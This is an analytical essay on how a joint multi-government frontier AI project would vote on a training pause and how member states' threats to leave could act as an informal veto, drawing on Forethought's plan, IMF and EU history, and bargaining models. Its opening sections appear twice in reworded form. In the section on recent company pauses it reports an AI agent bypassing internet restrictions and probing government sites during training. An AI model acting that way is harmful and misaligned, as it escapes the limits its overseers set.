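# Threats by member states to leave a joint AI project over a pause

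## How a joint AI project would decide on a pause

A joint AI project is a programme that several governments fund and govern together to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers who propose one usually model it on an existing collaboration, such as CERN (the European physics laboratory), Airbus (the aircraft maker) or Intelsat (which built the first global network of communications satellites). Their reasons include sharing a cost that few countries can carry alone and keeping the technology out of any single government's control. Those most concerned with safety add that a project with no close rival would be able to pause if its tests found something alarming. A pause is a decision by the joint project to halt some or all frontier training or deployment for a time.

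Governments may well disagree about when to pause. If most members want a pause and one does not, the dissenting member may lose the vote but still have bargaining power, because it can leave. An exit threat is a statement or signal that a member will withdraw unless the others change a decision. If the others fear the withdrawal enough, they may drop the pause even though they had the votes for it. This danger depends first on the voting rules, since a member that can block a pause by voting has no need to threaten to leave.

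### The state of the proposals in December 2026

In late October 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) still listed pooling resources to build frontier models as something that "some argue" for, alongside building national models, adopting AI faster and seeking leverage in the chip supply chain. Governments outside the United States had by then gained a new reason to consider such measures, because in June the US government had cut off foreign access to two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It later lifted the restriction.

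The agreements that governments signed or endorsed that year dealt with other matters. In July, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The San Francisco Declaration of November is an American-led promise to protect the supply chains behind AI (The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

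The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closer to a joint AI project. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it on 2 December 2026 with the support of the European Commission. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will be a joint lab for frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion. The plan seems more modest in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners account for €800 million over five years, part of it as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are still considering whether to supply 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night. They have yet to form the consortium that would own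 the lab. Its first research themes are models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation. EFAI may grow into a full joint project, but one that includes the United States, or that has no rivals at the frontier, remains a proposal.

### Why a single project might find it easier to stop

The most concrete version of that proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), Forethought means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It published the plan, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI", in January 2026 as work in progress. It expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not intend to continue this line of research.

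The case for pausing depends on the project having few competitors. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 computing operations outside the project without its approval. Non-members that also stayed below that limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. If this worked, the project would be so far ahead that it could stop for some months without a competitor taking the lead. Forethought thinks that even the ability to stop for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research itself. It concedes that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in exchange for more control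 over when to stop and start.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly argues that a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies could take the time to test its systems properly. These countries dominate the production of advanced chips, which would give the partnership a clear lead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a single government project could set one list of danger thresholds and keep to it. A company that promises to stop at a given level of danger has reason to relax that promise when a less careful rival overtakes it.

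Hastings-Woodhouse, though, is writing about a project that the United States runs alone, and her argument doesn't depend on other countries joining. The project loses little by pausing because it has a lead. Additional member states help only to the extent that they enlarge that lead, by bringing money, researchers and control over chip production, and Forethought itself lists slower and more bureaucratic decisions among the drawbacks of including them. The lead also exists because members have given up training frontier models on their own, so any member could make the project lose more by pausing if it left and resumed that work.

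### What can stop, and for how long

Recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic varied in how much work they covered. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported a narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, the riskier part of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced the broadest pause in September, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. The company said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models,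 along with any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no date for resuming and made the restart depend on new safeguards.

Two companies made these decisions without member states to consult, and no government could respond by withdrawing its money or data centres. The decisions still show that a pause can be partial, that it can cover research and internal use as well as products, and that it can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A government that would tolerate a two-week halt to one kind of training might oppose an open-ended halt to everything.

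Governments would not decide on every halt. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can stop a training run at once. Keeping it stopped requires a justification within the hour and approval from progressively more senior people, with an expert board making the final decision. The US president can also order a stop directly. If a joint project copied this procedure, the first hours of a pause would pass before member governments could formally object. Threats to leave would come later, when someone proposed extending the halt for weeks or months.

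### The votes in Forethought's plan

Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity, the ownership share each member acquires by investing. The United States holds 52 per cent. The other eight founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) together hold 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked the members. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to additional members. Companies and individuals may buy some of it, but they receive profits without votes.

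Most decisions need a simple majority. In the main text of the plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. How much this omission matters depends on who buys the 23 per cent of equity. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes if countries buy all of it, but 52/77, or about 67.5 per cent, if companies do, because equity held by companies carries no votes. That is just over two-thirds.

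| | Countries hold the 23% (100 points vote) | Companies hold the 23% (77 points vote) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other founding members | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 13.0% |
| Buyers of the 23% | 23% | no votes |
| Who can impose a pause by simple majority | US alone | US alone |
| Who can block one | US alone | US alone |
| Who can impose a pause by two-thirds of votes | US with at least 14.7 points from others | US alone |
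| Who can block one | US alone, or others with more than 33.3 points between them | US alone |

Under a simple majority, the American government decides alone. A two-thirds rule constrains it only in the left-hand column, where the United States and all eight founding partners together reach 67 per cent, a third of a point above the threshold. If one partner with an average share (just under two points) dropped out, the United States would need votes from the newer members. In the right-hand column the constraint disappears, which requires companies to hold at least 22 of the 23 points. The same figures would also apply before the first sale if unsold equity carries no votes.

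It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent of equity carries votes. Forethought ties votes to equity and gives the votes to countries, which suggests that it does. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive beyond those of non-members in good standing, which suggests that it does not. If the reserved equity carries no votes, company purchases of 12 percentage points of equity would be enough to give the United States two-thirds of the votes by itself.

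The condition about founding members would fix this. It requires six of the nine founders to agree, whatever their equity, so any four can block a decision. Four of the smaller founders might own only seven or eight per cent of the project between them. Together they would have a veto under the main text but almost no power under the draft treaty.

### A decision missing from both lists

Neither of Forethought's lists of major decisions includes a pause. The list in the main text covers alignment targets (the values and limits developers train a model to follow), the release of model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who has them run the model) and deployment decisions. The longer list in the draft treaty adds others, such as choosing a contractor, admitting members and amending the treaty. On a natural reading, a halt to training is therefore an ordinary decision, which the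 United States could impose or prevent alone.

Deployment works differently because it requires approval. If releasing a model takes two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members, any four founders can in effect pause deployment by withholding their agreement, without ever proposing a pause. The dissenting member would then be the United States, which is the largest investor and hosts half of the project's computing capacity. It is less clear whether the four could also withdraw a model already in use, since the draft treaty refers only to when to deploy one.

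The draft treaty has one possible place for a rule on training, the responsible scaling policy that development must follow. This policy requires a supermajority of votes. AI companies use the term for commitments that tie further development to safety measures, with thresholds fixed in advance. Members could write into the policy that training stops when a model shows a given capability. They would then hold the hard vote early, before anyone knew whose interests the stop would hurt. A sceptical delegate might doubt that this would end the matter, because someone must still decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and unless the policy provides otherwise, that looks like an ordinary decision again.

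## How a joint AI project would decide on a pause

A joint AI project is a programme that several governments fund and govern together to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers who propose one usually model it on an existing collaboration, such as CERN, the European physics laboratory; Airbus, the aircraft maker; or Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Their reasons include sharing a cost that few countries can bear alone and keeping the technology out of any single government's control. Those most concerned with safety add that a project with no close rival could stop for a while without losing its lead if its tests revealed something alarming. A pause is a decision by the joint project to halt some or all frontier training or deployment for a time.

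Governments may well disagree about when to pause. If most members want a pause and one does not, the dissenting member may lose the vote but still have leverage because it can leave. An exit threat is a statement or signal that a member will withdraw unless the others change a decision. If the others fear the withdrawal enough, they may drop the pause even though they had the votes for it. The risk of this depends first on the voting rules, since a member that can block a pause by voting doesn't need to threaten to leave.

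### The state of the proposals in December 2026

In late October 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) still listed pooling resources to build frontier models as something "some argue" for, alongside national models, faster adoption and seeking leverage in the chip supply chain. Governments outside the United States had a new motive by then, because in June Washington had cut off foreign access to two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It later lifted the restriction.

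The agreements that governments signed or endorsed in 2026 dealt with other matters. In July, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration of November is an American-led promise to protect the supply chains behind AI, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

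The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closer to a joint project. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it on 2 December 2026 with the support of the European Commission. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is to be a joint lab for frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* suggests something more modest. Private partners account for €800 million over five years, part of it as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are still considering whether to supply 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously. They have yet to form the consortium that would own the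 lab, and its first research themes are models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation. EFAI may grow into a full joint project, but one that includes the United States, or that is the only developer of frontier models, remains a proposal.

### Why a single project might find it easier to stop

The most concrete version of that proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", and by AGI (artificial general intelligence) it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought published the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It does not intend to continue this line of research for now.

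The proposal would make pausing easier by limiting competition. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10^27 computing operations outside the project without its approval. Non-members that also kept to this limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. If all this worked, the project would be so far ahead that it could stop for some months without losing its lead. Forethought thinks that even the ability to stop for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. It concedes that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in exchange for more control over when to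 stop and start.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies would have a clear lead, because the US and its allies dominate the production of advanced chips. The partnership could therefore take the time to test its systems properly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a single government project could set one list of danger thresholds and keep to it, whereas a company that promises to stop at a given threshold has reason to relax the promise when a less careful rival overtakes it.

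Hastings-Woodhouse is writing about a project that the United States runs alone, though, and her argument applies fully to that case. The project would lose little by stopping because of its lead. Additional member states help mainly by enlarging that lead with money, researchers and control over chip production, and Forethought itself lists slower and more bureaucratic decisions among the drawbacks of including them. The lead also exists partly because members have given up training frontier models on their own. This gives them a way to make a pause harder, since a member that leaves may resume that work and shrink the lead.

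### What can stop, and for how long

Recent pauses at two AI companies differed in scope. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's halt was narrower. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and, for several weeks, the riskier part of its reinforcement learning.

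OpenAI went furthest in September, after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

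Companies made all of these decisions. Neither firm had member states to consult, and no government could respond by withdrawing its money or data centres. The episodes still show that a pause can be partial, can cover research and internal use as well as products, and can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A government that would tolerate a two-week halt to one kind of training might fight an open-ended halt to everything.

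Not every halt would come before governments. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can stop a training run at once. Keeping it stopped requires approval from progressively more senior people, and an expert board has the final say. If a joint project copied this scheme, the first hours of a pause would be over before governments had time to object. Threats to leave would come later, when someone proposed extending the halt for weeks or months.

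### The votes in Forethought's plan

Voting power in Forethought's plan is based on equity, the ownership share each member acquires by investing. The United States holds 52 per cent. The other eight founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) together hold 15 per cent. Forethought reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked the members. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to further members. Companies and individuals may also buy some of it, but they receive profits without votes.

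Most decisions need a simple majority. In the main text of the plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. How much this omission matters depends on who buys the 23 per cent of equity. If countries buy all of it, all the equity carries votes, and the American share of the votes is 52 per cent. If companies buy all of it, only 77 per cent of the equity carries votes, and the American share rises to 52/77, or about 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds.

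| | Countries hold the 23% (100 points vote) | Companies hold the 23% (77 points vote) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other founding members | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 13.0% |
| Buyers of the 23% | 23% | no votes |
| Simple majority: who can impose a pause | US alone | US alone |
| Simple majority: who can block it | US alone | US alone |
| Two-thirds of votes: who can impose a pause | US with at least 14.7 points from others | US alone |
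| Two-thirds of votes: who can block it | US alone, or others with more than 33.3 points between them | US alone |

Under a simple majority, the American government decides alone. A two-thirds rule would constrain it only if countries hold most of the voting equity. The United States and all eight founding partners would then have 67 per cent, a third of a point above the threshold, so after losing one partner with an average share (just under two points), the United States would need votes from newer members. If companies hold at least 22 points of the 23 per cent, the constraint disappears. That may sound unlikely, but the same figures would apply before the first sale if unsold equity carries no votes.

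It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent of equity carries votes. Forethought ties votes to equity and gives them to countries, which suggests that it does. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive beyond those given to non-members in good standing, which suggests that it does not. If the reserved equity carries no votes, company purchases of 12 percentage points of equity would be enough to give the United States two-thirds of the votes by itself.

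The main text's condition about founding members would require six of the nine to agree, whatever their equity, so any four could block a decision. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, four of them would own 7.5 per cent of the project. Together they would have a veto under the main text but very little power under the draft treaty.

### A decision missing from both lists

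Neither of Forethought's lists of major decisions includes a pause. The list in the main text covers alignment targets (the values and limits developers train a model to follow), the release of model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who has them run the model) and deployment decisions. The longer list in the draft treaty adds items such as the choice of contractor, the exclusion of would-be members and amendments to the treaty. On a natural reading, a halt to training is therefore an ordinary decision that the United States could impose or prevent alone.

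Deployment works differently because it requires approval. If six founding members must agree to release a model, as in the main text, any four founders can block the release by withholding their agreement, in effect pausing deployment without proposing a pause. The dissenting member would then be the United States, which is the largest investor and hosts half of the project's computing capacity. It is less clear whether the four could also withdraw a model that is already in use, since the draft treaty refers only to when to deploy one.

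Under the draft treaty, development would have to follow a responsible scaling policy, which members adopt by a two-thirds supermajority. AI companies use this term for a set of commitments that tie further development to safety measures, with thresholds fixed in advance. Members could write into the policy that training stops when a model shows a given capability. They would then hold the hard vote early, before anyone knew whose interests the stop would hurt. Someone would still have to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that would probably be an ordinary decision unless the policy provided otherwise.

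Hastings-Woodhouse goes further. In her scheme, work stops unless a supermajority of the board approves it at each of four points: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems. If Forethought's members adopted that rule with a two-thirds threshold, slightly more than one-third of the votes would be enough to stop the work. America's partners would have 48 per cent, enough to do so, if countries held all the equity for sale. If companies held that equity instead, the partners would have 32.5 per cent and would fall just short.

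### Equal votes, consensus and consultation

Belfield considers some alternatives to a majority shareholder. If a pause requires consensus, a single member can prevent it, so a member who opposes the pause would not need to threaten to leave. If continuing requires consensus, a single member can force a pause. Under one vote per state, the rule in the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, five of Forethought's nine founders could impose a pause on the other four. The United States would have only one of the nine votes and might lose. Having supplied half of the money and half of the computers, it would then have strong reason to use that contribution as leverage.

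For this reason, Belfield instead expects Washington to decide and its partners to receive notice or give advice. The allies could still complain or leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which other countries have real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the rest.

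Belfield counts the allies' freedom to leave as a safeguard. The American government would have to act in ways that most participants could broadly accept, which lowers the chance of one leader making a very risky decision. But an ally could threaten to leave to prevent a pause, just as it could to prevent a reckless training run.

### A project without a dominant member

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose lead drafter works at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that would leave out both the United States and China. It focuses on "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing that are too small to sustain frontier development alone. In October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other G7 countries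 together had 79,000. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Members would pool these resources in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states. They would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and could receive access and licensing rights in proportion. Some countries could join as founders and others only as research partners. Abecassis and colleagues set no voting shares, out of deference to the founders. They also offer no rule for a pause. They want fast decisions and warn against the lengthy consensus processes that slowed some earlier collaborations. They favour state oversight, with operational autonomy for an appointed leadership. Under that model, the director might well decide whether to halt a training run, with governments free to object afterwards. EFAI divides responsibilities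 in a similar way. The states are to own the lab through their consortium, while the lab chooses projects and allocates computing time.

With no member near 52 per cent, a pause would depend on a coalition, and several governments might each be able to block it. The reason for pausing would also be weaker, because American and Chinese developers would go on training while the bridge powers paused. The argument for pausing from a commanding lead would not apply, and a dissenting member could object that the halt did little but put the whole partnership further behind. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership for sovereignty, bargaining power and more trustworthy systems, and they hold that it need not lead the frontier to be worth having.

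### The argument against relying on a majority

A member that opposed a pause could reuse threats that Forethought suggests allies might make to bring the United States into the project: to withhold chips or the machines that make them, to close their markets to American AI products, or to start their own "Airbus for AGI". Members could still make some of these threats after signing the treaty. Forethought adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies want only small concessions from Washington. Giving up a pause that most members thought necessary for safety would be a much larger concession, so they would look harder at whether the threat was real.

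The worry about exit threats depends on four premises. If all four are true, a joint project can have enough votes for a pause and still continue training.

1. The dissenting member has a worthwhile outside option. The outside option is what a member can expect to get if it leaves, such as a national AI programme or a place in somebody else's.
2. The other members believe that it would carry out its threat.
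3. Its departure would leave the others worse off than not pausing at all. It is not enough that they would prefer a pause with everyone on board.
4. The majority foresees this and does not pause.

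## When a threat to leave works as a veto

A member state that stops a pause by threatening to leave has an informal veto. It can block decisions because the other members fear its exit, not because the voting rules allow it to. The strength of this veto depends partly on how well the member would fare outside the project and partly on how its departure would affect the others.

### Exit, voice and the informal veto

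Hirschman (2008) points out in *Exit and voice* that exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) are not mutually exclusive. Governments usually try voice first. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, states often leave only after debate, voting and backroom deals have failed, and they use the exit to press the other members for changes.

A threat to leave is a form of voice backed by the possibility of exit. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that exit causes losses and that an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Members who have a say in policy then receive a share of the total gain from avoiding exit. On this account, an objection to a pause could influence the decision even if it convinced nobody, because giving way would avoid a damaging departure.

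A threat to leave works as an informal veto when the other members give up a pause they still want. If the dissenting member instead persuades them, for example by showing that the project's engineers misread an alarming test result, they drop the pause because they no longer want one.

A formal veto is a right under the rules to block a decision, and a member can use it even if it has nowhere else to go. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* treats veto rights and exit clauses as separate protections for weaker states. Voting weight is a member's share of the votes, which may or may not be enough to block a decision. In Forethought's plan, a small founding member has very little voting weight and no formal veto of its own, but it might have an informal one if the project depended on something it could take away.

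These kinds of power often occur together. The United States has 17 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), yet it "runs the show", according to a PONARS Eurasia summary of research by the political scientist Randall Stone. Part of that control is formal, because the IMF's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes and the United States can block them alone. Ordinary loans need only a simple majority, so American influence over them must have another source.

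It may be hard to tell afterwards which kind of power stopped a pause, because the minutes would record only that the members withdrew the proposal. A useful test is whether they would still have withdrawn it if the dissenting member had been unable to leave. If so, the member either had no informal veto or didn't need it.

### How an outside option changes the choice

The United Nations Security Council is a well-studied case in which one state can act without the others. Its five permanent members hold formal vetoes. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models a superpower that can also act outside the Council, alone or with an ally. A member that dislikes a proposed intervention would ordinarily compare it with no intervention and veto it. If the superpower will intervene anyway, the member has to compare the proposal with an intervention that the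 Council does not control. It may then accept a proposal it would otherwise have blocked.

The superpower still has to compromise, and Voeten finds that the resulting agreements usually fall short of what it wants most. He also finds that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to unilateral action that everybody would have preferred to avoid. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied his argument to Syria, where an American threat of air strikes preceded a deal with Russia to remove the government's chemical weapons.

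Voeten's superpower uses its outside option to get something done, whereas a member that opposes a pause would use its own to prevent one, but the effect on the other governments is similar. Before the threat, they can choose between continuing to train models and a pause that binds everyone. If they believe the threat, their only alternative to continuing is a pause that leaves one government free to train models by itself.

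*Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (Slapin 2009) considers exit alongside two other sources of bargaining power, voice and exclusion. The revised version of Slapin's model in *Veto Power* (2011) has two players, one that wants a large change and a "laggard" that wants a small one. Suppose the majority wants a twelve-month pause and the dissenting member wants a two-month pause. Each government is one unit worse off for every month the pause differs from its ideal length. If the dissenting member had a formal veto, the majority would propose a four-month pause. Four months is as far from two as no pause is, so the dissenting member would have no reason to reject it.

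Without a formal veto, the majority can insist on twelve months. The dissenting member loses ten units if it stays. If it leaves, both sides follow their preferred policies, but each also suffers a separate loss, such as damage to its reputation. The dissenting member will therefore leave if its loss from leaving is below ten units. If the majority foresees this, it can let the member go, or back down and offer four months, losing eight units. It will back down if it would lose more than eight units from the departure.

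The offer also has to be good enough to keep the dissenting member in the project. That member still loses two units from a four-month pause, so it would leave anyway if it lost less than two by leaving. The threat to leave would then give it no leverage, because no concession in the game could make it stay. If it would lose more than ten units by leaving, the majority can impose the full twelve months and the member will stay.

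Slapin's model suggests that an informal veto might shorten a pause without preventing it, provided the dissenting member sees some value in a short pause. A member that wanted no pause at all would veto even a short one.

In Slapin's model, the majority gets exactly the policy it wanted after an exit, and its only loss is the member who left. But an AI project that paused while a former member kept training would not get what it wanted from the pause, because the former member might build the dangerous system itself. Most of the harm from the exit would come from this failure of the policy, and damage to anyone's reputation might be minor by comparison.

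Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, says a state has structural power if it has an attractive outside option that also harms other states. The state need not use the option, and Stone argues that the key to exploiting structural power is to avoid having to use it openly. An informal veto over a pause would be closer to structural power than to what he calls "informal power", which means getting results outside normal channels, for example by lobbying an organisation's chief executive.

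In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone argues that strong and weak states strike a bargain in many organisations. Weak states get more formal control in ordinary times than their resources would justify, and in return they let powerful states take over temporarily when those states have intense interests at stake. The bargain arises because a state with an attractive outside option can't commit itself to obeying rules that hurt it badly. But if the powerful state interferes too often, membership stops being worthwhile for the weaker states, and they may leave too.

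A pause in frontier training is likely to be among the decisions a powerful member cares about most. If Stone is right, the smaller members' votes would protect them on routine matters but not in a dispute over a pause. For example, if four founders in Forethought's plan blocked a deployment, Washington could threaten to withdraw its computing capacity, which might make their formal veto difficult to use.

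Smaller members might be able to make similar threats together. Stone notes that European Union countries, acting as a group, can sometimes make effective threats to leave another organisation because they are so committed to the Union. In a joint AI project, the dissenter could therefore be a bloc of governments, none of which could make a serious threat alone.

### Two conditions and an invented example

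These accounts suggest that a threat to leave works as an informal veto under two conditions. The threat must be credible, meaning the dissenting member would gain more by leaving than by staying through the pause. It must also be effective, meaning the other members would rather continue training than pause without that member. Stone's definition of structural power includes a version of each condition, since it requires an outside option that attracts its owner and harms the others.

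This example and its figures are invented. Countries A, B, C and D run a joint project by majority vote, with one vote each. A, B and C want a twelve-month pause and D objects. D values staying in the project through the pause at $40 billion and leaving at $60 billion. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent if all four countries pause and 6 per cent if the project does not pause. If A, B and C pause and D leaves, the chance is 7 per cent, including the risk from whatever D does alone.

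Suppose, for simplicity, that A, B and C care only about the chance of a catastrophe and that all four governments know the figures. Suppose too that a project that keeps training is worth more than $60 billion to D, so D would stay if the others gave up the pause.

D's threat to leave is credible because leaving is worth $20 billion more to it than staying through the pause. The threat is effective because the chance of catastrophe would be 7 per cent if the others paused and D left, compared with 6 per cent if all four continued training. A, B and C therefore continue training, although they have three of the four votes and would all prefer a pause that included D. The 6 per cent risk is three times what it would have been if D had been unable to leave.

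Changing one figure is enough to break either condition:

| | D stays through the pause | D leaves | Risk if all pause | Risk if the project continues | Risk if A, B and C pause without D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $40bn | $60bn | 2% | 6% | 7% | Training continues; risk 6% |
| Leaving is worth less to D | $40bn | $30bn | 2% | 6% | 7% | All four pause; risk 2% |
| D's exit is less dangerous | $40bn | $60bn | 2% | 6% | 4% | A, B and C pause, D leaves; risk 4% |

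In the second row, D could do as much harm by leaving as before, but it would lose $10 billion. The others know this, so they pause and D stays. In the third row, D is as willing to leave as it was with the original figures, but A, B and C would rather pause and accept a 4 per cent risk than continue at 6 per cent. D's threat is credible, but it fails and D leaves.

In that last case, D's departure doubles the risk from 2 to 4 per cent but doesn't give D an informal veto. A government that measured the threat by the damage D could do to a full pause would overestimate D's power. The relevant comparison is between the risk of pausing without D and the risk of continuing. With the original figures, these differ by one percentage point, while giving up the full pause raises the risk by four points.

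The comparison also depends on how dangerous the training has become. If continuing carried an 8 per cent risk and the other figures stayed the same, A, B and C would pause and let D leave, because that would carry a 7 per cent risk. All else being equal, D's threat would have most force when the warning signs were moderate. In practice, the risk of letting D leave may also rise, because research that is more dangerous inside the project may also be more dangerous in D's hands.

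### Britain's threat of 1974 and its change of tactics

Slapin tests his model on Britain's early years in the European Community. Britain joined in 1973, and the following year a new Labour government under Harold Wilson threatened to leave unless it got better terms. Slapin argues that Wilson had little to lose by leaving. In a spring 1974 survey, 33 per cent of British respondents called membership a good thing and 39 per cent a bad thing, and 68 per cent said they would be relieved or indifferent if Britain left. The country could also have turned back to the European Free Trade Association, a looser trading group it had recently left.

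The other members had more to lose, because a British exit could reduce their trade with Britain and revive a competing trade group, and Denmark was seriously considering leaving too. By March 1975, Wilson had obtained easier access for food from Commonwealth countries, especially New Zealand dairy products, and a budget formula that Slapin values at more than £100 million a year. Wilson then campaigned to stay in.

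This fits both conditions, though Slapin acknowledges that nobody can quantify the costs of exit precisely. Part of his evidence is also weaker than it may seem. He notes that Britain's share of German trade rose from about 4 to 8 per cent between 1974 and 1984, but that was mostly after Wilson had won his concessions. German ministers might have expected the growth, but the later figures can't show what Britain was worth to them in 1974.

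The Community accounted for 33 per cent of British trade in 1974 and about 43 per cent by the time Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979, so leaving would have harmed Britain more than before. Thatcher blocked Community business instead of threatening to leave, and in 1984 she won a rebate of two-thirds on Britain's budget payments. This fits Slapin's claim that formal vetoes matter more as leaving becomes more harmful. But the contrast between the Labour and Conservative governments doesn't isolate the effect of trade, because they differed in many other ways, including their supporters' attitudes to Europe.

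The possibility of leaving could also work against Britain. Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, gives two examples, relying on earlier work by Gerald Schneider and Lars-Erik Cederman. When the members negotiated a European monetary system in 1978, France and Germany answered British resistance by threatening to go ahead without Britain. Thatcher later accepted majority voting on the internal market after a similar threat of exclusion. If the other members of a joint AI project could manage without the dissenting one, they might likewise tell it to accept the pause or leave.

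### The empty chair crisis

France applied a different kind of pressure in 1965, when the European Communities had six members. The European Commission, which proposes Community laws, wanted to combine a new system for financing farm subsidies with giving the Communities their own revenue and the European Parliament more power over the budget. France wanted only the farm money. President Charles de Gaulle also objected to a treaty provision that would extend majority voting in the Council of Ministers from January 1966.

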